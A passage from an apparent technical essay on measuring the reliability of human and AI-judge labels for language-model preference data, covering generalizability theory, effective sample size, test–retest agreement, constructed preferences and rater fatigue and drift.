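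$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{ir}}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{io}}{n_o} + \frac{\sigma^2_{iro}}{n_r n_o}$$

The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of the remaining variance that comes from the items:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_\delta}$$

A single label has an error variance of 0.60, so its coefficient is 0.40. The other rows of this table each use ten queries per item.

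| Design | Item×rater error | Item×occasion error | Residual error | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rater, 1 occasion | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1 rater, 10 occasions | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| 2 raters, 5 occasions | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| 5 raters, 2 occasions | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| 10 raters, 1 occasion | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| 10 raters, each on a different occasion | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.87 |

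Ten queries cut the residual to a tenth in every design, because each answer has its own random error. They cut the item×rater error only if they go to different people. With one rater, that error stays at 0.25, so her coefficient cannot exceed 0.40/0.65, or about 0.62, however often she answers. Ten raters on a single day have a similar but milder problem because that day's mood affects them all, so five raters on two days do just as well.

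The last row shows the prediction for any ten labels under the i.i.d. assumption. The Spearman–Brown formula, the classical rule for how reliability grows with repetition, gives 0.87 regardless of who answers and when. Brennan makes the same point with an invented writing test in which two raters mark three essays per person. Doubling the number of essays raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.82, rather than the 0.85 that Spearman–Brown predicts, because the same two raters mark all six essays.

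This coefficient leaves out severity, which matters when a response has to pass a fixed mark. For that case, the *absolute error variance* adds the effects that shift all scores together:

$$\sigma^2_\Delta = \sigma^2_\delta + \frac{\sigma^2_r}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_o}{n_o} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ro}}{n_r n_o}$$

Replacing the relative error with this gives a second coefficient, the *index of dependability*, which is never higher than the first. For a single label, these two coefficients are the intraclass correlations from the earlier example with a 100-point scale, 0.75 without severity and 0.6 with it.

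Both coefficients also depend on whose preferences the developer wants to learn. If Ines were the only customer, her taste for brevity would be one of those preferences, and the item×rater component would move from the error to the signal. Her ten labels would then have a coefficient of 0.65/0.685, or 0.95, instead of 0.58. The rater facet is called *fixed* in this case and *random* when the raters stand for a larger group.

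Whether a score is meant to cover only the task that was set or other tasks of the same kind can change published figures just as much. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, analysed exam writing by 30 learners of Chinese. For emails, the coefficient for one human rater and one task was 0.85 when the score covered only that task, and an ordinary correlation between two raters estimates this figure. The coefficient fell to 0.54 when the score was meant to cover other tasks of the same kind.

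### Severity and taste in pairwise comparisons

Suppose one rater scores responses A and B in the same sitting. The difference between the two scores is

$$X_A - X_B = (\nu_A-\nu_B) + (\nu_{Ar}-\nu_{Br}) + (\nu_{Ao}-\nu_{Bo}) + (\nu_{Aro}-\nu_{Bro})$$

Subtracting one response's rating from another's removes the rater's severity, the general mood of the day and the rater's own mood, but only if the same person rates both responses.

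The item×rater effects don't cancel in a comparison, because they differ between A and B. If Ines adds five points to A for being short and takes five from B for being long, the gap between them changes by ten points. Switching from scores to comparisons therefore removes the error caused by harsh raters, but not the error caused by raters wanting different things.

With some further assumptions, the components also give an accuracy *p* like the one in the query bounds. If all the effects are normally distributed, a single rater with the invented components would pick the better of two random responses about 72% of the time. By Hoeffding's formula, reaching 99% accuracy would then take about 50 votes. If all the votes came from one rater, however, averaging her judgements would never raise accuracy above 79%. Averaging the judgements of ten raters on one day would raise it to 85%.

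### The effective number of labels

Developers often want one average over a whole dataset, such as the share of comparisons in which people prefer a new model to an old one. Suppose the dataset has *n* labels, with *m* from each rater. Each label's error has variance σ², the errors in any two labels from the same rater have correlation ρ, and errors from different raters are independent.

The variance of the sum of all the errors has two parts. The labels themselves contribute *n*σ². Each label also has *m* − 1 others from the same rater, and each of these *n*(*m* − 1) pairings adds a covariance of ρσ². Dividing the total by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

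$$\text{Var}(\text{average error}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

Independent labels would have a variance of σ²/*n*. The correlated labels are therefore worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

This is the effective number of labels. The term in square brackets is the *design effect*, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

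Even a small correlation between labels from the same rater can greatly reduce the effective number of labels. Suppose 50 raters give 2,000 labels each, for a total of 100,000. With ρ = 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 1,999 × 0.02, or about 41, and the effective number of labels is about 2,440. A confidence interval that ignored the correlation would be too narrow by a factor of more than six.

More labels from the same raters hardly help. The effective number of labels can't exceed the number of raters divided by ρ, which is 2,500 here, and even a million labels would bring it only to 2,494. Spreading the original 100,000 labels over 500 raters would raise it to about 20,000.

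*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) solves the formula for the number of correlated labels needed to match a given number of independent ones. For a single rater with ρ = 0.02, it takes 196 labels to match 40 independent ones and 2,401 to match 49, and no number of labels can match 50.

The formula applies to averages in which a rater's errors tend to go in the same direction, such as a model's overall win rate or, roughly, the weight that a reward model learns to give to length. Each estimate has its own ρ, because a rater may have a strong preference about length and none about politeness. The formula doesn't apply in the same way to the score of a single response that ten people each judge once, because *m* is then 1. It also overstates the loss when comparing two sets of prompts if every rater judges both, because part of each rater's error cancels.

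*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the result is exact for a plain average of errors only if the error variances are equal. If raters do different amounts of work, the average workload can replace *m*, but this approximation is too optimistic when a few people give most of the labels.

The same arithmetic applies when different raters make the same mistake on the same item. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 AI judges to check product data and found an average correlation of 0.36 between their errors. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, although it still did better than any single judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes, and the panel did not meaningfully beat its best member. Human raters probably share fewer errors than models with similar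 training, but a question that misleads everyone has the same effect on both.

### Variance components in real data

Bayerl and Paul (2007), in *Identifying Sources of Disagreement*, used generalizability theory to reanalyse a 1991 language annotation study in which four teams transcribed speech into phonetic symbols. The data were percentages of agreement, so the variance components describe what made agreement rise or fall, not how the labels themselves varied. The level of detail in the transcription accounted for 34% of the variance and the type of consonant for 26%. Differences between the teams accounted for 0.4%, although a combination of team, consonant and speech material added about 6%. Agreement was 89% for broad transcriptions and 64% for detailed ones, so a simpler transcription scheme would have raised agreement far more than new teams.

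Verhelst reports an even smaller role for raters in PISA, the international school assessment. When four raters marked the same reading answers in each of five countries, rater severity and its interactions with students and questions each accounted for less than 0.3% of the variance, and the residual accounted for between 3% and 8%. The PISA organisers had written careful marking rules and checked that raters followed them. Because of these results, they let a single rater mark each remaining answer.

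The choice of rater affects scores much more when a task leaves room for personal taste. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, analysed 239,521 ratings of biomedical papers by 12,649 experts. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, had three Bangla speakers score the emojis that eight language models chose to summarize each of 290 sentences.

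Two other studies used language models as the raters. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how pleasant or concrete each word is, and repeated each query five times. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) compared models that scored people's symptoms. The table gives each component as a percentage of the variance, and a dash means the component is included in the last column.

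| Study | Items | Severity | Item×rater | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues (people) | 18 | 26 | – | 56 |
| Sadab and Sakhawat (people) | 7 | 29 | 23 | 41 |
| Kriegmair and Wulff (models) | 32 | – | 17 | 51 |
| *Language-model ratings of depression* (models) | 11 | 30 | 8 | 51 |

Differences in rater severity account for more variance than differences between items in all three studies that report severity. This favors pairwise comparisons, which remove severity differences. Item×rater variance is harder to predict. In Kriegmair and Wulff's data, it ranged from 5% when raters judged how pleasant a word is to 34% when they judged whether a word seems masculine or feminine. A developer therefore can't safely apply a figure from one kind of question to another.

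Ward and colleagues also estimated how differently the experts weighted a paper's merits, such as being a new finding or a technical advance. In this fuller model, these differences accounted for 49.5% of the variance, while papers and journals together accounted for 7%. The 49.5% figure is probably too high an estimate of item×rater variance. The experts tagged a paper's merits at the same time as they rated it, so the tags partly record their opinions. Experts had also thought the papers worth recommending, so the papers varied less in quality.

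Sadab and Sakhawat mainly wanted to rank the eight models, so in their D study the object of measurement is the model and the sentences are a facet. A standard test that treated the three raters as fixed found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When the raters were treated as a sample of Bangla speakers in general, none of the differences was significant. Removing one rater changed the top-ranked model in two of the three cases. One rater gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji, while another showed no clear preference for length.

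They calculate that a coefficient of 0.8 would require 27 raters, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough. Even 27 seems too few. Applying Brennan's formula to their published mean squares gives a negative variance estimate for the models, which is set to zero by convention. With that estimate, the data contain no evidence that the models differ, so they can't be used to calculate how many raters would be enough to rank them.

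In the case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, the largest source of variation in errors depended on how an error was defined. Four people judged whether one sentence follows from another. When an error meant a departure from the consensus, the variance was 0.55 for items, 0.09 for raters and 0.05 for labelling rounds, on the log-odds scale of a logistic model. When an error meant a label that the rater later rejected, item variance fell almost to zero and rater variance rose to 1.41. People disagreed with each other about the hard items, but each person mostly stood by their own reading.

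Song and colleagues compared two human raters with seven AI models. The AI models differed less from one another in severity, and so in average score, than the human raters did, but they ranked the students less consistently. With two story tasks, two email tasks and two raters, the coefficient was 0.81 for the human raters and 0.71 for the AI models.

Leaving out the rater components can make a benchmark score seem much more precise than it is. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied a safety benchmark in which three AI judges assessed 141 responses. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the benchmark's average score, and the item×judge interaction for another 16.7%. These are shares of the variance of an average, so they aren't comparable with the table above. In simulations, ordinary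 confidence intervals missed the right value more often as the number of items grew, because the intervals narrowed while the error from the choice of judge stayed the same size.

### Where the theory can mislead

The model adds effects together, but real effects may not be additive. Fatigue might ruin Marek's answers to hard queries without affecting his answers to easy ones. The theory would put much of this effect in the residual, where it looks like random mistakes. The theory also treats occasions as random draws from a stable set, so a lasting change like Ruth's needs a model that accounts for the order of the days.

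The standard formulas assume that scores are evenly spaced, so that the step from 1 to 2 means as much as the step from 4 to 5. A choice between two responses isn't such a score, and analysts model it with logistic or item-response models. The assumption may be harmless for some scales. Ward and colleagues refitted their basic model, treating the ratings as ordered but with no fixed spacing, and got nearly the same split.

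Small panels are a more serious problem. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial with simulated data, estimated the severity variance of three AI raters at 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A supervisor with only three raters, Ines, Marek and Ruth, would be equally uncertain about how much raters in general differ, even though the D study's formulas would still give a coefficient to two decimal places.

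A high coefficient, like high agreement, doesn't show that the scores measure the right thing. Kishore gave all three simulated AI raters the same bias toward long texts. The bias increased the variance between items, so it counted as signal and raised the coefficient. Only a separate check against human scores and text length revealed the bias.

Verhelst uses a music contest to illustrate a related problem. If a student plays a piece once for the whole jury and has a bad moment, every jury member hears it, and a larger jury won't correct for it. Developers who compare language models have the same problem when each model writes one response per prompt. A model may produce an unusually poor response, and more raters would only measure the quality of that response more precisely. To find out how good the model usually is, the developer needs more responses from it.

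The last obstacle is that everyday rating data are rarely crossed. In *Evaluating human scoring using generalizability theory*, Bimpeh, Pointer and colleagues (2020) had to adapt the standard method to routine exam marking in the UK, where different pairs of raters see different sets of answers. Public datasets also often leave out what a G study needs. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reports that HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two open sets of ratings of AI responses, include only the three raters who agreed most, out of up to five, for each item. Variance components estimated from these datasets would make raters look more alike than they were.

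## When the same rater answers the same question differently

Researchers rarely ask the same rater the same question twice. The 56 papers in the count that Harvey and colleagues cite are 0.07% of the total. One person they interviewed about annotation work said, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Researchers also haven't agreed on how long to wait before asking again. The rater may remember the first answer after a few minutes and may have changed their mind after a few months.

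### Studies with repeated questions

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compares chatbot responses that draw on a user's stored memories with responses that don't. Participants supplied queries from their own ChatGPT histories, read two responses to each, and compared them on a five-point scale running from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

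| First answer | Same response preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

These raters were judging answers to their own questions, so misunderstanding what someone else wanted can't explain their reversals. But the sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 79% for the overall figure, and the interval would probably be wider if it accounted for all the answers coming from only ten people. The 15-point difference between "much" and "slightly" is in the expected direction but could easily be chance.

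Two other studies from late 2026 report higher figures. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, two researchers labelled uses of the phrase "rather than" as annoying, legitimate or unsure. In each batch, each rater saw 40 early items again later under new identifiers. In the main set, one rater gave repeated items the same label 76% of the time and the other 84%. In a second set, both did so 80% of the time. The two raters agreed with each other on 74% of the items in the main set and 69% in the second.

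Those percentages are higher than the memory study's 68%, but so is the agreement expected by chance. Each rater called nearly 80% of the uses from 2026 papers legitimate, so chance alone would produce a match about 65% of the time, compared with 50% in the memory study. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.3 for the first rater and just under 0.6 for the second in the main set, and 0.36 in the memory study. The first rater was therefore no more consistent than the people in the memory study.

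In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale. Each person saw three pairs a second time, with the two responses in reverse order, after at least 12 other items. The raters gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating moved by more than one point. That is fairly impressive with five options, although the repeats came soon enough for some people to remember their answers. Ratings of meaning were the most repeatable, even though different people agreed least on them. This suggests, though only weakly with 24 repeats, that people had their own steady ideas of what counts as the same meaning.

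Reversing the two responses in a repeated pair is a useful precaution in preference tasks too. A rater who always clicks on the left response will then contradict themselves every time, whereas they would look perfectly consistent if the order stayed the same.

Average ratings from many people are much steadier than one person's ratings. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 30 new people re-rated 30 items, and their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the original averages. Another 30 people rated slightly reworded versions, and the correlation was 0.97. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares ways of placing advertisements in chatbot responses, split its human data into random halves and found reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966.

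Figures like these are possible even when individual raters are quite erratic. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if single ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the average of 30 has a reliability of 0.97. A mistake that every rater makes wouldn't lower the figures either.

### From test–retest agreement to accuracy

Suppose a rater is right with probability *p* on every question, and errors on the two occasions are independent. The rater then gives the same answer twice either by being right both times or by being wrong both times, so the test–retest agreement *a* is

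$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Solving for *p*, and assuming that the rater does at least as well as a coin toss, gives

$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

For the memory study's 68%, *p* is 0.80. A rater with this *p* is right both times in 64% of cases and wrong both times in 4%. Ines, who repeated 40 of her 50 answers, has a *p* of 0.89. The "right" answer here is the one the rater would choose more often, and it may be wrong by any other standard.

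The confidence interval for the 68% figure implies an accuracy between 0.69 and 0.88. By Hoeffding's formula, a 1% error requires 62 votes at the lower accuracy and 16 at the higher. The memory study also counts a repeat as a match only if the person prefers the same response again, so a switch to "about the same" is a miss. If ten of the 24 misses were switches of this kind, people who chose a side both times would have chosen the same one in 51 of 65 cases, or 78%, which implies an accuracy of 0.88.

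The conversion also assumes that every pair is equally hard. A rater who always picks a clear favourite in 36% of pairs and tosses a coin on the other 64% would also have a test–retest agreement of 68% (0.36 + 0.32), because half the coin tosses match. But this rater's average accuracy would be 0.68, not 0.80.

These two cases are the extremes. The conversion can be rewritten as 2*a* − 1 = (2*p* − 1)², where 2*p* − 1 is the margin. When pairs vary in difficulty, 2*a* − 1 is the average squared margin, and the average margin lies between that value and its square root. If errors are independent and the rater never does worse than chance, 68% agreement therefore means an average accuracy between 68% and 80%.

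A developer should spend money differently in the two cases. If accuracy is 0.80 on every pair, repeated votes will correct errors everywhere. In the mixed case, one vote is enough for the easy pairs, and more votes won't settle the others. The developer loses nothing by leaving those unsettled, since the rater has no preference between the responses.

Repeated mistakes are more dangerous than independent ones because they raise the agreement rate. A rater who always picks the longer response has a test–retest agreement of 100%, so the formula gives an accuracy of 100% even if the longer response is better only 60% of the time. Less extreme cases can produce an ordinary agreement rate. Suppose 20% of pairs contain something that leads the rater to make the same mistake every time, and on the rest the rater is right 72% of the time, with independent errors. Agreement is again 68%, but accuracy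 is 58%.

The converted figure is therefore best read as an upper limit, unless people really changed their minds during the three days. In that case, some of the reversals weren't errors, and their answers were more accurate at the time than the formula implies.

Inconsistent labels also limit how well a reward model can score when researchers test it on them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained a model to predict which response a user would prefer, and tested it only on "much better" pairs because the others had proved so unstable. The model was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for a language model prompted directly. When people repeated comparisons, their own "much better" answers predicted their second answers only 74% of the time, though the model's task was slightly easier because its test pairs contained no ties. A developer who expected 95% accuracy would need the model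 to predict users' preferences better than their own earlier answers do.

### Absent, constructed and stable preferences

All of these calculations assume that the rater has a preferred answer to return to. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often have no preferred answer in *Position*, a conference paper on whether RLHF labels reflect genuine preferences. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Later psychologists, including Paul Slovic, argued that people often form a preference only when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind.

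Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in two existing datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected ratings of chatbot responses from 1,500 people in many countries, without giving them guidelines on what makes a response good. For *PluriHarms* (2026), raters in the United States scored how harmful prompts were. Both datasets record who gave each rating, so researchers can search for questions that the same person happened to answer twice.

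Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. To measure similarity, they used a small language model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. In PRISM, they paired prompts with a similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means identical. For PluriHarms, they lowered the threshold to 0.7 because nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, about one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's own scores.

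By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

For a stricter test, they narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 cases in which one person had given different scores to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. They sorted these cases into four kinds:

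| Kind of response | What it is | Example from PRISM | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | A routine reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot, and a different consideration may win next time | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
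| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the response or misunderstood the task | A response that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater cares about the subject but hasn't quite decided | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

Each kind calls for a different remedy. Ghafouri and colleagues would drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the question for constructed preferences, and fix the task or screen the raters for artifacts. Only genuine preferences, which should stay the same after a delay and when the question is reworded, are suitable for training as they are. They are also the only kind for which it makes sense to ask how to represent people who want different things.

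Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms to test whether rewording a prompt changes a rater's score. Seven pairs of prompts passed the similarity threshold, and the researchers judged three of these to be the same request in different words. One pair was a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one rater scored one version 100 for harm and the other 0. Across the three pairs, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of the 281 comparisons, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 5% of comparisons for a harmless pair about executives at Goldman Sachs, and in 22% and 24% for the two technical pairs.

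Finally, they asked whether inconsistent raters distort the overall result. They had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into 36 harm themes and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance in random sets of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to the spread of the scores. On average, the half of raters with lower ratios scored prompts 13 points higher for harm than the other half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the high-ratio raters reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

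### Problems with these figures

The reported inconsistency rates overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical responses. In the other 70, the person gave different scores to different responses, as a rater should. For example, someone who gave "Jacob Zuma" 10 points and the answer about Cyril Ramaphosa 85 would count as inconsistent because both responses answer the same question.

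The same flaw may explain an odd result in the paper's robustness check. With the same threshold of 0.9, this check finds 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 55% of them count as inconsistent instead of 20%. The rate is almost the same for loosely similar prompts (0.6) as for identical ones. If raters were reacting to changes in wording, identical prompts should produce fewer inconsistencies. The rate probably stays high because most of these pairs contain different responses.

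In PluriHarms, the threshold of 0.7 let in pairs of prompts that differ in substance. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares students' grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps about them. Their average harm scores were 28 and 51. Ghafouri and colleagues expected raters to score the second prompt higher, and they also expected one prompt to score higher in each of three other pairs. Yet about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies they counted are cases where a rater scored the prompt expected to be more harmful over 15 points higher. The three reworded pairs give a much fairer estimate of inconsistency, although three pairs are too few to show much about prompts in general.

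The 44 exact repeats are real contradictions, but they can't show how common contradictions are, because the sample includes only cases with a gap of at least 15 points. The paper also doesn't give the time between the ratings. The four-way sorting relies on judgement too. The researchers identified non-attitudes mainly by asking whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content, so it isn't surprising that they put all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, in that category. The person who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have had no view, or may have been scoring it against the other responses on the screen or judging how well it fitted the conversation.

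The evidence linking inconsistency to permissive ratings is even weaker, because the variance ratio involves no repeated questions. Suppose two people score five prompts about weapons, ranging from a history question to instructions for a bomb. One gives all five between 90 and 100. The other gives 5, 20, 60, 90 and 100. The second person has a much larger variance within the theme because they distinguished between prompts that the first scored alike. Comparing each person with their own scores elsewhere only partly corrects for this. Raters who score nearly everything harmful close to 100 will have high averages and little spread, so the 13-point difference could arise without anybody contradicting themselves.

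Filtering by this ratio might therefore remove careful raters, or raters whose views are more permissive but fairly stable. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, politics and psychological traits hardly predicted the ratio, so the filter doesn't seem to remove any recognisable group disproportionately. But it still removes permissive raters, and the resulting rise in the average harm score is an improvement only if those raters were wrong.

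The paper lacks a baseline for the 18.6% figure, which comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws five raters for each prompt and takes their majority verdict. The appendix reports that, compared with drawing from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the raters came from the low-ratio half and for 11 when they came from the high-ratio half. These counts are hard to reconcile with a single figure of 18.6%, but they suggest that some prompts are so close to the dividing line that almost any change in the pool will change the verdict. Drawing from a random half of the raters would have shown how many reversals to expect from that alone. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether this kind of filtering produces a better reward model.

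### Reversals that the Bradley–Terry model expects

Defenders of standard practice can reply that the Bradley–Terry model already allows for people who contradict themselves. If each answer is a fresh draw with the probability that the formula gives, the reward gap determines how often a rater will repeat a choice:

| Reward gap | Accuracy | Test–retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
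| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 1.4 | 80% | 68% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

On this view, the 68% in the memory study means only that a typical pair had a gap of about 1.4. The model also predicts the higher agreement for "much better" pairs than for "slightly better" ones. Constructed preferences fit the model too. If different considerations come to mind on different days and a rater prefers A on three days out of four, A has a modest advantage, which a reward model can reasonably learn. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for constructed preferences.

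Effects that all go in one direction are harder for the model to handle. The average harm score for the nuclear reactor request was 80 in one wording and 65 in the other. If the 91 raters had only made independent errors, most of that difference would have cancelled out, as it did in the other two reworded pairs, where the averages differed by about a point or less. The raters may have seen a real difference between the reactor prompts, since one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. If they didn't, a model trained on such labels would learn to treat certain technical phrases as signs of danger.

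Mistakes on easy questions are also hard to explain with the Bradley–Terry formula. Two responses in PRISM merely repeated the user's words. One was scored 47 and 1, and the other 91 and 50. The reward gap between either response and any sensible answer would be large, so the formula would make a reversal very rare. But people who aren't reading will reverse themselves at the same rate however large the gap is. Such lapses might also account for some of the "much better" choices in the memory study that raters didn't repeat three days later, but the agreement rate can't distinguish lapses from small gaps, because both lower it.

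Raters can also answer repeated questions consistently but interpret them differently from one another. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect this, and suggest interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria, or testing statistically whether different groups read an item differently.

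When a rater has no preference, the harm depends on how they choose. If raters choose at random between two equally good greetings, the Bradley–Terry model will correctly fit a gap close to 0, and the developer will only have wasted some labels. If they pick the longer greeting, the model will learn that length is valuable. They will also pick the longer greeting the next time, so they would score among the most reliable raters on a test–retest check despite having no preference.

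## Fatigue within a session and drift between sessions

Fatigue and drift can make a rater who answers well on average answer badly at particular times. Fatigue makes it harder for the rater to tell good responses from bad ones. Drift leaves that ability intact but changes how good a response must be for the rater to call it good.

### What averaging can repair

Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, represents each of these problems with a separate parameter in a model where a rater forms a partly random impression of each essay. The rater's *discrimination*, *d*, is the distance between the average impressions of essays of different quality. The *criterion*, *c*, is the impression an essay has to exceed to earn a higher mark. Fatigue lowers *d*, and a change in severity changes *c*.

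An invented example shows why the difference matters. Raters' impressions of bad chatbot responses average 0 and their impressions of good ones average *d*, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Fresh raters have a *d* of 2 and accept any response whose impression exceeds a criterion of 1. Tired raters have a *d* of 1 and a criterion of 0.5. The table also includes alert raters whose criteria have all risen by 1.5, and alert raters whose criteria have moved independently, by amounts with a standard deviation of 1.5.

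| Raters | Good response accepted by one rater | Bad response rejected by one rater | Good response accepted by a majority of 25 | Bad response rejected by a majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 84% | 84% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Tired | 69% | 69% | 98% | 98% |
| All stricter by 1.5 | 31% | 99% | 2% | over 99% |
| Drifted independently | 71% | 71% | 99% | 99% |

If half the responses are good, a single strict rater is right 65% of the time, nearly as often as a tired one. A majority vote corrects the tired raters' mistakes, but a majority vote among strict raters rejects almost every good response. The raters who drifted independently have typically moved as far as the strict ones, but in different directions, so a panel of them is very accurate.

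A majority vote can stay correct when raters drift together. If they share any criterion between 0 and 2, a vote among enough of them would still sort both kinds of response correctly. An average score or acceptance rate is more sensitive to drift because any shared change moves it, and collecting more labels only makes the shifted figure look more precise.

Strictness lowers both scores in a pairwise comparison equally, so a strict rater in this example still picks the better response 92% of the time, compared with 76% for a tired rater. A change in taste like Ruth's doesn't cancel out, because it affects only some responses. If she now adds 3 to her impression of every cautious response, she will pick a good response that sounds confident over a bad one that sounds cautious only 24% of the time. If her colleagues have read the same news about invented sources, adding their comparisons will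 increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer.

Fatigue mainly wastes money. By Hoeffding's formula, one of Marek's late labels is worth a quarter of an early one. If he began his last half hour with a paid 15-minute break that brought him back to 90%, he would produce half as many labels, but together they would be worth twice as much. This holds only if his late errors are independent. Errors from a habit of picking longer responses would accumulate like shared drift.

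### Fatigue in image labelling and radiology

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, looked for falling accuracy in CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Average accuracy was 94.9%. Mou and colleagues compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 images with their accuracy on the last 100, and found that it fell by more than ten percentage points for 18 workers. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks, extra questions meant to catch careless raters.

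Some falls of this size would occur by chance. If everyone had a constant accuracy of 95%, the difference between the two halves would have a standard deviation of about three points, and roughly one person in the dataset would fall by more than ten, clearly fewer than the nine who did. But people differ in accuracy, and less accurate people have noisier scores. Someone with a constant accuracy of 85% has about a 2% chance of such a fall, so 200 such people would produce about four. A fairer test would compare the number of people whose accuracy fell by more than ten points with the number whose accuracy rose by that much, since chance causes as many rises as falls.

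Even if all nine falls are real, they affect about one person in 300. The individual records also don't look much like gradual tiring. One rater, who failed the attention checks, was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another rater's accuracy dropped to about 15% for around 20 images near the middle of the session and then recovered completely. A lapse like that adds about 16 errors, which is enough by itself for a ten-point fall between halves. This rater still passed nine of the ten attention checks, since a short lapse is easy to miss with only one check for every 20 images.

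Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who interpreted mammograms at a workshop. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning.

This is a large difference, but specificity alone can't show that the radiologists had become less able to read the images. In the model above, moving the criterion by about 0.37 toward caution would lower specificity by the same amount. Radiologists who made that change would recall more healthy people and also catch more cancers. Fatigue would be the better explanation if they caught the same number of cancers or fewer.

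Another radiology study that Mou and colleagues use shows a pattern more typical of fatigue. It compared 117,402 preliminary reports by trainee radiologists with the final versions after senior staff reviewed them. Similarity between the two versions fell over each working day but rose again around midday, and it recovered less toward the end of the week. Breaks seem to reverse the decline, so a lasting change of standard is an unlikely cause. But similarity between texts isn't the same as diagnostic accuracy, and the reviewers may also edit differently at different times of day.

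Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist whose accuracy follows this weekly pattern. When they scaled the pattern to the range of accuracy that real radiologists had shown on chest X-rays, the changes were too small to affect when their system should consult the radiologist, so they amplified them for the experiment.

### Crowd workers over several months

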